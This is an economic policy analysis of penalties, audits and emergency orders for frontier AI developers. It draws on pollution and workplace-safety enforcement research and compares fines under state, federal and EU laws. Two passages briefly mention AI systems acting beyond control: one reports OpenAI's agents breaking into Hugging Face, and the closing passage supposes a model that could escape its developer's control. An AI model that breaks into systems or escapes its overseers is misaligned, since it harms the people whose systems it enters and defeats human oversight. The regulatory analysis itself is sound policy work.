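The increase in fines is partly due to worse violations, not just a worse record. To separate the two, Blundell and colleagues modeled each plant's decision to invest in pollution control. They inferred from plants' behavior how much plant operators disliked fines, inspections and high priority status, then simulated how the same plants would act under other rules.

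In one simulation, every violator paid the same fine regardless of its record, total fines were unchanged, and pollution damage rose by 164%. In another, the flat fine was high enough to keep damage at its original level, and plants paid 519% more in fines.

Escalation has this effect because cleanup costs differ between plants. Plants with low costs invest after a first violation, when fines are still low. Plants with higher costs wait to invest until they become high priority violators and face higher fines. Under a flat fine, these plants have much less reason to invest. In the working paper, whose estimates differ slightly from the published ones, the share of plants in high priority status rose from 1.3% to 30% when fines stopped escalating.

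Raymond showed that Harrington's result may fail when costs differ and the agency doesn't know them, but Blundell and colleagues found that such differences made escalation more valuable. When they assumed in their working paper's simulation that all plants had the same costs, the damage rose by only about 21%, so the headline figure depends heavily on how they modelled the differences between plants. That figure also reflects more than the effect of fines, because the simulation removed any other burdens of being a high priority violator.

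The working paper estimates that a quarter in high priority status was as unwelcome to the average plant as a $10,900 fine, even before counting the extra inspections and fines. Harrington's model leaves out this kind of burden, which gives plants a reason to stay in good standing even if they always comply. Making the escalation even steeper would achieve little, though, since doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by less than 3%.

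### Twice the inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), by the team that ran the audit experiment in Gujarat, tested whether more inspections improve compliance. The team worked with the pollution regulator to roughly double the number of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants, and chose at random which plants in that group would receive the extra visits.

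Pollution fell only slightly. Most of the plants that responded would have been just above the legal limit and moved to just below it. This was surprising, because nearly all the plants already had equipment that could cut pollution sharply if they switched it on, and the regulator sometimes shut polluters down.

Officials already had a good idea which plants polluted most. Half of the plants normally received less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest could expect ten. The extra random visits found many more plants at one or two times the pollution limit, but no additional ones at five or ten times the limit.

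The regulator also punished only extreme polluters. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, says that an average plant would escape a penalty even if an inspector came every day. It compares the regulator to a traffic officer who impounds the car of one speeding driver in a hundred.

The extra visits raised the chance of an inspection (*a*) mostly at plants where the chance of a sanction (*s*) was close to zero. Where *s* was high, the regulator was already visiting often, so another visit added little. A state that pays for more audits of AI developers but sues only after a disaster could expect an equally weak response.

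Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This is evidence for letting inspectors decide where to go, but not for letting them decide freely whom to punish. Most plants could disregard a visit in large part because the regulator habitually ignored ordinary violations.

That habit may have come from having the wrong penalties. Closing a plant is a drastic response to pollution slightly above the limit, so officials seldom did it. The researchers recommend milder penalties, imposed more reliably, such as a charge for each unit of pollution. A modest fixed charge for each missed safety test could work the same way for AI developers, because an official might impose it without having to decide whether the case deserved a lawsuit.

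Even the informed officials knew little about what plants did between visits. They judged a whole year's pollution from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each. They would learn more from sensors that report continuously, but the researchers warn that the regulator might not be legally able to punish a plant based on sensor readings, because the law defined violations in terms of in-person visits. AI legislation could avoid this problem by stating from the start that automatic test logs count as evidence.

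Small improvements to weak enforcement may do harm. *Certainty of Punishment*, a statistical study of pollution, found that where enforcement was strong, making penalties more likely or more severe reduced pollution, and making them more likely had the larger effect. Where enforcement was weak, either change could be counterproductive, possibly because firms learn from an occasional small fine how cheap it is to break the rule.

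### Random inspections of workplaces

Inspections had a clearer effect on workplace safety in California. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because agencies usually send inspectors to dangerous workplaces. If inspected factories have more injuries than others, the inspections may have failed, or the factories may have been more dangerous to begin with. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), such comparisons can be highly inaccurate even when researchers try to adjust for the differences.

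California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency had not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of staying in business.

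Random inspections worked in California but did little in Gujarat. One likely reason is that California employers bear part of the cost of injuries, through compensation claims and lost work, so an inspector who points out a dangerous machine can save them money. When a textile plant in Gujarat runs its pollution equipment, it pays for cleaner air that mostly benefits its neighbours. By this reasoning, even when penalties are unlikely, inspections may improve a frontier developer's protection against theft more easily than its tests for biological weapons risks, because the developer itself loses from theft.

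In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the same three researchers later studied a federal program that had also assigned some inspections at random. They estimated that the federal agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. This agrees with the finding from Gujarat that well-chosen visits achieve much more than random ones. But a model of this kind has to be trained on records from thousands of workplaces.

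### When too many firms break the rule

An agency's threat to prosecute is more credible when few firms break the rules. Nyborg and Telle point out that prosecution is expensive and budgets are limited. An agency can put all its lawyers on a single violator and win the maximum penalty, but when many firms violate, each case gets less attention and the penalties shrink.

Suppose complying with the law costs each of five developers $4 million, and the attorney general's office can afford to pursue only one case properly, which would win $10 million. If the office divides its effort among several developers, the penalty for each falls in proportion. A single violator would face the full $10 million, so complying is cheaper when the other four comply. If all five violate, each faces only $2 million, so violating is cheaper. Either situation can continue indefinitely under the same laws and budget.

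The industry can also move from compliance to violation by accident. If two developers break the rule by mistake, a third that joins them faces a penalty of only $3.3 million, so all three then have reason to violate deliberately. Getting everyone to comply again would take a much larger enforcement budget than keeping them compliant.

Nyborg and Telle argue that warnings help prevent such accidents. Norway's pollution authority usually warns firms by letter first and prosecutes only those that fail to correct the violation. Firms that made an honest mistake fix it, so the authority can save its lawyers for those that refuse. The letter is usually enough, even though the authority rarely imposes severe sanctions.

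A warning would suit a developer that finished its tests three days late. It would be much less suitable for a deliberate violation, because a developer that expects a warning has little reason to comply before it comes. In Nyborg and Telle's model, the agency inspects every firm in every period and always spots violations, so a firm gains very little time by cheating. They acknowledge that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main difficulty. An auditor may discover a skipped test months after the model's release, when the developer has already profited and the public has already borne the risk.

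### Lower penalties for self-reporting

A regulator can spend less on detecting violations if it persuades companies to report their own. Kaplow and Shavell worked out the economics in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Burlando and Motta explain that offenders come forward when they would rather pay a reduced fine for certain than risk a harsh punishment.

In the earlier example, a violation worth $10 million had a 3% chance of leading to a $333 million penalty, so the expected penalty was about $10 million. Suppose the state offers to charge $9.9 million to any developer that reports a violation before anyone else finds it. A developer that has broken the rule will report it, because $9.9 million is slightly less than it expects to lose by keeping quiet. A developer that is still deciding whether to break the rule faces almost the same expected penalty as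 before, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence. The state learns of the violation without investigating and can use its investigators elsewhere.

The discount for reporting a violation has to match the chance of being caught. If developers gained $10 million by breaking a rule and the state charged only $5 million for a reported violation, they would break the rule, report it and keep the other $5 million. Nobody would report if the state charged $100 million.

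Under the Illinois cap, the expected penalty in that example is $30,000, so a developer that considered only the fine would pay no more than that to confess. An offer to halve the fine would attract reports only if the chance of a penalty were at least 50%. If better audits raised that chance from 3% to 9%, a developer would pay up to $90,000 to confess. Self-reporting can therefore supplement detection but not replace it. Nyborg and Telle mention Livernois and McKenna's more hopeful result that self-reporting can help regulators keep compliance high even when fines are low.

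Firms can have more reason to report their own violations if doing so protects their good standing. In Harrington's example, a trusted factory that violated lost an average of $10 a year to fines and another $50 to the risk of being moved into the watched group. If reporting its own violation let it keep its trusted status, the factory would pay up to $60 to report, six times what it would pay to avoid the fine alone. A state with small fines could therefore give developers a stronger reason to report their violations by promising not to scrutinize them more closely if they do.

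A developer that publicly admits to skipping a test may face lawsuits and bad publicity that it would probably avoid if the violation stayed hidden. If these would cost the developer $5 million, even waiving a $1 million fine entirely would not persuade it to report. The state could keep reports of minor violations confidential for a time, but the public would then know less about how developers behave.

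Developers with weak internal auditing may also fail to report violations because they don't notice them. A discount for self-reporting would at least give them no reason to avoid looking. It could also encourage them to report violations that the Illinois duty to report critical safety incidents may not cover, such as a skipped test that has caused no harm.

### With about five developers to watch

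Environmental and safety agencies choose which of thousands of sites to inspect, and much of what they achieve depends on choosing well. A state hardly needs to make that choice when there are only about five frontier developers and each must be audited every year. It also couldn't train a model to predict which developer will violate the rules, because five developers would provide too little data.

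Auditors still have to choose which records to examine within each company. The Gujarat results suggest that auditors should spend most of their time where there are signs of trouble, such as a team that missed an earlier deadline or a security alert that staff dismissed. They should probably also read some logs at random, since the signs may be misleading and the developer may be able to guess where an auditor who follows them will look.

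Escalation is easier to copy because it needs only a reliable record of each company's conduct. A developer whose audit found a material deviation could face quarterly audits, with the full reports going to the state. The state could also choose the auditor until two audits in a row found the developer in compliance. Developers would dislike these measures even if they meant to comply, so the measures could deter them in a way Harrington's original scheme could not. If the legislature let an agency impose them without going to court, a developer that deviated would also be much more likely to face them than a fine. The Illinois act gives its agency no express power to do any of this.

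However, the first step in this scheme still depends on an auditor that the developer chose and paid. If that auditor plays down a violation, the developer never enters the watched group. Escalation also gives developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor, because a critical report would have worse consequences for them. A state that adopts the scheme would need to back-check the audits of developers in good standing, not only of those with bad records.

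Leverage also weakens when a company cares little about the future. The factory in the example would still comply while watched if it valued a dollar next year at 50 cents today, but not at 40 cents. A developer that expects its next model to decide who leads the industry may hardly care how many audits it faces two years later. Yearly audits make this worse by delaying the consequences, whereas the EPA could change how it treated a plant within a quarter.

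Harrington's factory breaks the rule whenever it is trusted, which is about 69% of the time. An agency may be able to tolerate that if the result is somewhat dirtier air, which later compliance can improve. The same approach would be a poor way to enforce a promise to secure a dangerous model against theft, because a single breach could cause irreversible harm. For promises like that, the expected cost to the developer of a first violation has to exceed what it gains.

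## How large the fine would have to be

A developer considering breaking its framework will want to know the maximum fine. The three American states that regulate frontier developers cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The European Union can instead fine a company a share of its worldwide turnover, and that fine may exceed $1 billion for the largest developers.

| Law | Status | Highest fine | Separate fine for each day? |
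|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Only for missing disclosure statements ($1,000 a day) |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Framework duties from January 1, 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Only for missing or false disclosure statements ($1,000 a day) |
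| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill, since revised | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, the limit depends on turnover |

The California limit comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York limits come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). Illinois chose the same amounts as New York, as the law firm Latham & Watkins confirms in its summary of the signed act, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In all three states the fine depends on how severe the violation is, so a developer that finished its tests three days late would probably pay far less than the maximum.

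The $1 million daily fine appears in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the July text allowed fines of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. The European limit comes from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Commission fines companies for breaching the AI Act, so a developer that broke a promise in its own framework would risk a fine only if it also breached the Act.

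Lawmakers in California and New York considered much larger fines. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum of $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the cut to $1 million among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Another of those changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

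The 2026 amendments cut New York's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and set a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026) reproduces the older text, so anyone looking up the law can easily find the wrong figures.

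### What counts as one violation

None of the three state laws defines a single violation. Suppose a developer has promised to test each of its three models every six months for four kinds of danger, and it skips a whole round. An attorney general could call this one violation, or three (one for each model), or 12 (one for each missing test). If the developer doesn't make up the tests for 90 days, the highest possible fines are:

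| Violations counted | California | New York or Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $90 million |
| 3 | $3 million | $7 million | $270 million |
| 12 | $12 million | $34 million | $1.08 billion |

The New York and Illinois figures assume that every missing test after the first counts as a later violation. A court might instead reserve the $3 million fines for developers it had already penalised, and 12 missing tests would then cost at most $12 million in those states too. How a court counts violations could therefore matter more than lawmakers' tenfold cuts to the fines.

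The developer also has some influence over the count because it writes the framework. Promising "a round of testing" instead of naming 12 tests makes the lowest count more likely.

One lapse can also break several duties. All three states separately penalise misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. If the developer skipped the tests and then published a report saying it had run them, the state could seek a fine for the false statement as well as for skipping the tests.

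A court in Illinois or New York would probably not multiply the fine for a framework violation by the number of days it lasted. Both legislatures set a daily fine for missing disclosure statements but not for framework violations, and they could have done so for both.

The same low limits apply to fines for not having the audit that Illinois requires. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit thorough enough to check company procedures costs $1 million or more. A developer that cared only about money might therefore do better to pay the first fine than to hire an auditor. It could hardly hide the missing report, and later fines could reach $3 million, but the fine for having no audit is close to the cost of a good one. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill on verifiers, has the same limits and would apply them to any breach of its verification rules, including a refusal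 to show the verifier documents that it reasonably needs.

### Revenue and the gain from a violation

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. Daily fines of that size for 90 days would total only about half a day's revenue.

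These comparisons show that a leading developer could easily pay, but not whether a violation would be profitable. The gain *g* is what a company earns by breaking a rule minus what it earns by following it. Anthropic would have received most of that $185 million a day whether or not it ran a particular test. It also had high costs, and Fortune reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter.

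Company accounts don't show *g*, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The estimates below use Anthropic's revenue because the company has published it, not because Anthropic is especially likely to break its framework.

The largest gains probably come from releasing a model earlier. Suppose the promised tests would delay a new model by a month. Suppose also that the model would raise revenue by 5%, and that 40% of the extra revenue is left after paying for the computers that serve customers. For a company earning $185 million a day, each day of delay costs

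$185 million × 0.05 × 0.4 = $3.7 million.

A one-month delay costs about $110 million, and a three-day delay costs about $11 million on the same assumptions. A three-month delay to a model that would raise revenue by 15% costs about $1 billion. An increase of that size is possible, since Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in a single quarter, though new models were presumably only one of the causes.

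This calculation treats the delayed revenue as lost for good. That is reasonable if a newer model will replace the delayed one on the same date anyway, because the delay then shortens its time on the market. The true gain could be much larger if customers who go to a rival in the meantime never return, or close to zero if the company can run the tests while it prepares the launch.

If the tests wouldn't delay the release, a developer that skips them saves only what they cost. Suppose a round of tests takes 20 specialists six weeks, each specialist costs the company $1 million a year, and the computing costs as much as the staff. Skipping the round then saves the developer about $5 million.

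A developer could also gain by training or selling models with computing power it had promised to safety work. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.6 billion in the third quarter, judging by its revenue and operating loss. If 60% of that paid for computing, 1% of its computing power for three months cost about $105 million. The company might value it more highly if it couldn't buy enough chips at any price.

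All of these estimates leave out the harm a violation might do to the developer itself. That harm lowers *g* much more for a skipped security test than for a skipped test of biological weapons risks, and the real gain from skipping a security test might even be negative.

### The probability that each fine would need

Under the compliance condition, a fine deters only if its probability is at least *g* / *F*. The table shows this minimum for gains of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, which cover most of the estimates above. Where *g* / *F* is greater than 1, the fine would be too small to deter even if it were certain to be imposed, and the number in brackets is the gain as a multiple of the fine.

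| Gain from the violation | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | $90 million (90 daily fines) | About $2 billion (3% of turnover) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Impossible (10) | Impossible (3.3) | 11% | 0.5% |
| $100 million | Impossible (100) | Impossible (33) | Impossible (1.1) | 5% |
| $1 billion | Impossible (1,000) | Impossible (333) | Impossible (11) | 50% |

The fine in the last column is based on an assumed yearly turnover of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Only that fine can deter a violation worth $100 million to the developer, and only if at least 5% of violations lead to it.

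A single state fine can't deter a developer from pursuing any of the gains in the table, no matter how good the auditors are or how often the attorney general sues. One skipped test could break the law in California, New York and Illinois at once, but the three fines for a first violation would total only $3 million. To reach $100 million in fines, the Illinois attorney general would have to prove 34 separate violations.

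Better audits therefore add very little deterrence under the state limits, at least through fines. In the earlier example, more truthful reports raised the chance of a penalty from 3% to 9%. With a $1 million fine, that adds only $60,000 to the expected penalty, which hardly matters to a company that stands to gain $100 million. With a $2 billion fine, the same improvement raises the expected penalty from $60 million to $180 million, so the violation is no longer profitable.

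The European limit is also lower than it looks for a fast-growing company, because Article 101 of the AI Act applies the 3% to turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune. If that was typical of 2025, the company's yearly turnover was about $5.6 billion, and the Commission could fine it at most about $170 million in 2026. To deter a $100 million violation, the chance of that fine would have to be about 60% instead of 5%. For now, the company is much larger than its previous year's turnover suggests, but that gap will narrow once growth slows.

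The table also assumes that the authorities always impose the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed only a fifth of its $2 billion maximum, the probability needed to offset a $100 million gain would rise from 5% to 25%.

### The fine that each probability would need

A legislature can also start from the chance of a penalty and work out the fine, which is *g* / *p*.

| Gain from the violation | *p* = 3% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
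|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $333 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| $100 million | $3.3 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| $1 billion | $33 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |

The 3% column shows the weak system from the earlier example, with a lenient auditor and a state that acts on one report in five. The fine needed to deter a $1 billion violation in that system would be about half of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its current rate. A legislature is unlikely to authorize a fine that large, and a court is unlikely to impose it.

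If a violation had a 50% chance of being penalised, the fine could be much smaller. A $200 million fine, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue, would be enough for a violation worth $100 million. But to reach 50% with an audit every year, auditors would have to find 80% of violations and truthfully report 90% of those, and the state would have to penalise the developer in 70% of reported cases.

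Even the smallest fine in the table is $20 million, nearly seven times the highest fine for a single violation in any of the three states. The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 and New York's original limit for a first violation would also have been too low. New York's original $30 million limit for later violations would have deterred a $10 million gain if at least one violation in three led to a penalty. Tying the penalty to computing costs, as SB 1047 did, would have gone further. A $100 million fine for a first violation deters a $10 million gain if one violation in ten leads to a penalty.

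### Drawbacks of very large fines

If deterrence were the only concern, a legislature unsure about *g* and *p* could choose an enormous fine. But the law, the developer's assets and the reluctance of courts all limit how large the fine can be. Enormous fines can also do harm when courts are willing to impose them and companies can pay.

A very large fine risks making developers too careful, which economists call over-deterrence. Even a developer that believes it complies has reason to fear a fine, because frameworks contain phrases like "thorough testing" that a verifier may read more strictly than the company does. Suppose a developer has already done all the testing it considers useful, and another month of tests would cost $100 million and reduce its chance of a fine by one percentage point. If the fine is $100 million, the extra month saves the company $1 million in fines on average,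 so it releases the model. If the fine is more than $10 billion, the extra month saves more than it costs, so the company waits, even if the tests reveal nothing. People who would have benefited from the model, such as medical researchers, have to wait as well.

The usual argument against large fines, that they make companies too cautious, is weaker here than in most industries, because how much caution is too much depends on the harm a violation could cause. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 million, so at *p* = 3% a fine of $333 million makes the developer bear all of it. If skipping the test instead raised the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected harm would be $500 million and the matching fine about $17 billion. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough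 to say which fine is excessive. A legislature can still reduce needless caution by defining the required tests precisely, since a developer that knows exactly what is required has no reason to do much more.

Large fines also make verifiers' mistakes more expensive. A verifier may misread a test log, or wrongly conclude that the developer didn't try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose a developer that fully follows its framework has a 1% chance each year of an undeserved fine. This would cost it an average of $10,000 a year if the fine is $1 million, and $100 million a year if the fine is $10 billion. Among five such developers, a court would wrongly impose a fine about once in 20 years. With fines of $10 billion, developers would spend heavily on lawyers to prevent that, which would slow the justified cases too. The error rate is probably lowest for plain facts, such as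 whether a test took place, and highest for questions of judgment. The largest fines would therefore be safer for missing tests and forged records than for tests that a verifier considered superficial.

A developer facing a larger fine also has more reason to hide a violation. Suppose it can spend $5 million on concealment to cut the chance of a penalty from 10% to 3%. If the fine is $20 million, concealment saves only $1.4 million in fines on average and isn't worth the money. If the fine is $1 billion, concealment saves $70 million in fines on average. A violation that earns the developer $100 million would then be profitable despite the $1 billion fine, because concealment lowers the expected loss from $100 million to $35 million, made up of $30 million in fines and $5 million for the concealment.

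To deter even developers that hide their violations, the state would do better to keep the $1 billion fine for open violations and add about $2.2 billion for deliberate concealment than to raise the fine for everyone to about $3.2 billion. Developers that had broken a rule would then have a reason not to hide it. The three state laws penalise misleading statements, but they cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, the same as for a skipped test, so they add very little to the fine a developer risks by lying.

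Developers can also protect themselves by promising less. Suppose a well-meaning company has a 5% chance each year of missing a particular deadline, and half of such lapses lead to the maximum fine. With a $1 million fine, keeping the deadline in the framework costs the company $25,000 a year on average. With a $2 billion fine, it costs $50 million, and the company's lawyers will want to replace the deadline with a promise to test "as appropriate". The state may then collect no fines and learn less than before about how the developer tests its models.

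Scaling the fine to the severity of the violation helps with this, because an accidental delay would then cost far less than the maximum. But a legislature that wants large fines probably also has to set some of the framework's contents. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have combined the two by imposing daily fines and having the regulator write minimum requirements for frameworks and review those requirements every year. The three states let developers decide what their frameworks contain, so large fines there would be more likely to lead developers to make vague promises.

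A fine that a leading developer barely notices could ruin a smaller one. Ninety daily fines of $1 million equal about half a day's revenue for Anthropic, but 18% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covered even smaller companies if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A company that had earned just over $50 million in that time, or about $17 million a year, could have owed more than five years' revenue. Its investors might pay the fine because they had already spent so much, or they might close the company. If large fines drove smaller developers out, customers would have fewer companies to choose from, and verifiers would depend more on each remaining client.

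### Daily fines and fines based on turnover

A fine can grow with the length of the violation or the size of the company, and each method avoids some of these problems.

A daily fine stays small for a developer that quickly corrects a mistake. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a test that is three days late costs at most $3 million, and one that is a year late costs up to $365 million. The developer therefore has a reason to run a missing test even after it has released the model. The fine also grows while a violation goes undetected, which partly makes up for slow audits. If a yearly audit finds a violation that has lasted the whole year, *F* is $365 million, and a 27% chance of a penalty is enough to deter a gain of $100 million. If the violation ends after 90 days, the fine is at most $90 million, so even a certain penalty would not deter that gain.

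But a $1 million daily fine can't deter a violation that earns more than $1 million a day, however long it lasts. If the chance of a penalty is only 10%, the fine can deter only violations that earn less than $100,000 a day. On the earlier assumptions, a developer that used an amount of computing power equal to 1% of Anthropic's for sales instead of safety work would gain about $1.1 million a day, so it would still profit even if a penalty were certain.

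Daily fines may also be hard on a company that doesn't know it has broken a rule. A developer that believes its tests are adequate could owe more than $300 million for one misunderstanding if the auditor disagrees eleven months later. A legislature could avoid this by starting the daily count when the developer knew, or should have known, about the violation. Developers would then have some reason to avoid finding out, unless the law made clear that "should have known" covers companies that don't check their own compliance.

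It is also unclear how to apply a daily count to a single event. A misleading statement might be one violation on the day the company publishes it, or a new one every day it stays on the website. The FRONTIER Act refers to "each day during which a violation continues", which leaves the question to the courts.

Fines based on turnover deal better with differences in company size, because the gain from an early release also grows with revenue. In the example of a one-month delay, a company with $500 million in yearly revenue would gain about $820,000 by releasing on time, and a fine of 3% of turnover would be $15 million. A 5.5% chance of that penalty would deter the company, and the same chance would deter one that earns $68 billion. A fixed fine of $1 million would deter the smaller company if the chance of a penalty were at least 82%, but it would not deter the larger one even if the penalty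 were certain.

The cost of testing doesn't grow with revenue in the same way, because a small developer's model may need as many tests as a large developer's. If a round costs $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue will skip it unless the chance of a $15 million fine is at least 33%. For a company that earns $68 billion, a 0.25% chance of being fined is enough to make testing worthwhile. The European limit on fines is never below €15 million, which makes it more effective against smaller companies. Without that minimum, a company with €100 million in turnover would face a fine of at most €3 million, less than it would save by skipping the round. But the minimum also lets the Commission fine a company with €20 million in turnover three quarters of its annual revenue, so small firms lose some of the protection that a percentage limit would give them.

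Worldwide turnover is also a poor measure of how much a company does with AI. A company with a turnover of $400 billion a year, mostly from advertising, would face a fine of up to $12 billion over an AI model that might bring in very little. A laboratory that has spent billions on training but has nothing to sell yet would face only the minimum. The cost of computing, which SB 1047 used, tracks the scale of AI development more closely in both cases. But developers often keep that cost secret and could argue over which experiments belong to which model.

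None of these methods solves the problems of false findings, concealment and vague promises, which grow with the fine however the law calculates it. Raising the chance of a penalty does more, because it allows a smaller fine. Suppose again that a compliant developer has a 1% chance of being fined by mistake. If a real violation has a 3% chance of being penalized, deterring a $100 million gain takes a $5 billion fine, and the compliant developer loses $50 million a year on average. If that chance is 50%, a fine of about $204 million is enough, and the compliant developer loses only about $2 million a year, provided that stricter enforcement doesn't also produce more mistakes.

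## Sanctions other than fines

A legislature that caps fines can still raise the penalty *F* by other means. The government can take a model off the market or publicise a developer's violation. It can also give verified developers an advantage in lawsuits, so that losing this advantage becomes part of the penalty. Audits strengthen these threats only if a verifier's findings can trigger these sanctions.

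### Emergency orders

Members of Congress proposed shutdown powers soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates to the same week, details how such a power could work.

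Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop developing, selling or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and last at most 45 days. The developer would first get a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could then request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. At this stage, the developer could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds.

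To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Renewing the order would require a new finding based on the facts at the time. A federal court could overturn a final order that was unreasonable or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so developers couldn't avoid it by renaming the model.

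That bill is still in committee. Trahan announced the revised version in November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, whereas most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

### The cost of 45 days

The cost of a suspension depends mainly on how much the model earns and whether its customers can switch to the developer's other models. As in the earlier estimates of *g*, the estimates below assume that a developer earns $185 million a day and keeps 40% of extra revenue after paying for the computers that serve customers.

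| Suspended for 45 days | Lost revenue per day | Lost profit | Chance needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model that had raised revenue by 5% | $9.25 million | $167 million | 60% |
| The main model, which earns half the revenue, if half of that moves to the developer's other models | $46.25 million | $833 million | 12% |
| Every model | $185 million | $3.3 billion | 3% |

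Even the cheapest of these suspensions costs far more than a $1 million fine. If customers who provided 2% of the developer's revenue left for good, it would lose another $540 million in profit each year. It might also have to keep paying for computers it no longer needed to serve customers, though it could use some of them for research.

A developer that ignored the order and kept selling its main model would keep $18.5 million a day in profit and risk a fine of up to $10 million a day for each violation. If a court counted one violation a day, ignoring the order would still be profitable. The bill therefore relies on stronger measures. A court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and anyone who willfully defied the order, or told others to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The prison term would apply to the manager who makes the decision, who might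 not care much about a fine the company pays.

### Why officials would seldom use the power

A suspension also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. Hospitals, software companies and others may depend on the model, and some can't replace it within a day. Suppose suspending the main model would cost its users $1 billion in lost work, and officials fear a catastrophe costing $500 billion. Even if the suspension were certain to prevent the catastrophe, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of one during those 45 days was above 0.2%. An audit report that a developer skipped a round of tests gives officials little basis for an estimate that high.

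The legal threshold creates the same difficulty, because the Secretary could suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, and skipping a test breaks the framework even if the model is harmless. If one violation in a hundred led to a 45-day suspension of the developer's main model, the expected loss would be about $8 million. That is well above the $30,000 expected loss from a 3% chance of a $1 million fine, but it would not deter a violation worth $10 million to the developer.

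Letting a developer avoid suspension by fixing the problem weakens deterrence further. A developer that released a model a month early by skipping its tests might have gained about $110 million. If officials warned it of a suspension, it could run the tests for $5 million and keep the other $105 million. The threat would get the tests done, which matters a great deal if they reveal a danger, but it would give the developer little reason to run them on time.

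Pollution officials in Gujarat had a similar problem: they could close a plant but rarely did so for ordinary violations. The July text partly avoids this by letting the Secretary restrict a model just for certain users or purposes, or just until the developer adds a particular safeguard. An order might block detailed help with virology while leaving the rest of the service running. Officials would probably be more willing to issue such an order, but it would still require an imminent catastrophic risk.

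A legislature could set a lower threshold for milder restrictions, such as delaying a developer's next release if an audit found that the developer had skipped tests to release the previous model early. If the early release gained the developer one month, and half of such violations led to a delay, a two-month delay would remove the gain on average. The legislature would not need to estimate *g* in dollars, because a month's delay costs a successful developer more than a struggling one. If only 10% of violations led to a delay, the delay would have to be ten months, which would again be drastic enough to make officials hesitate and could also keep a safer model from replacing an older one.

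### Restricting sales in Europe

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a company to restrict the sale of a general-purpose model, or to withdraw or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Commission could use this power in more cases than the Secretary could under the July text, because Article 93 does not require an imminent catastrophe and sets no 45-day limit.

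On the same assumptions as before, a developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose about $167 million if it couldn't offer its main model there for 45 days, or $1.35 billion over a year. That is a substantial financial threat. But the restriction would be a weak defence against a model that could escape its developer's control, because the company could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it in its American offices.

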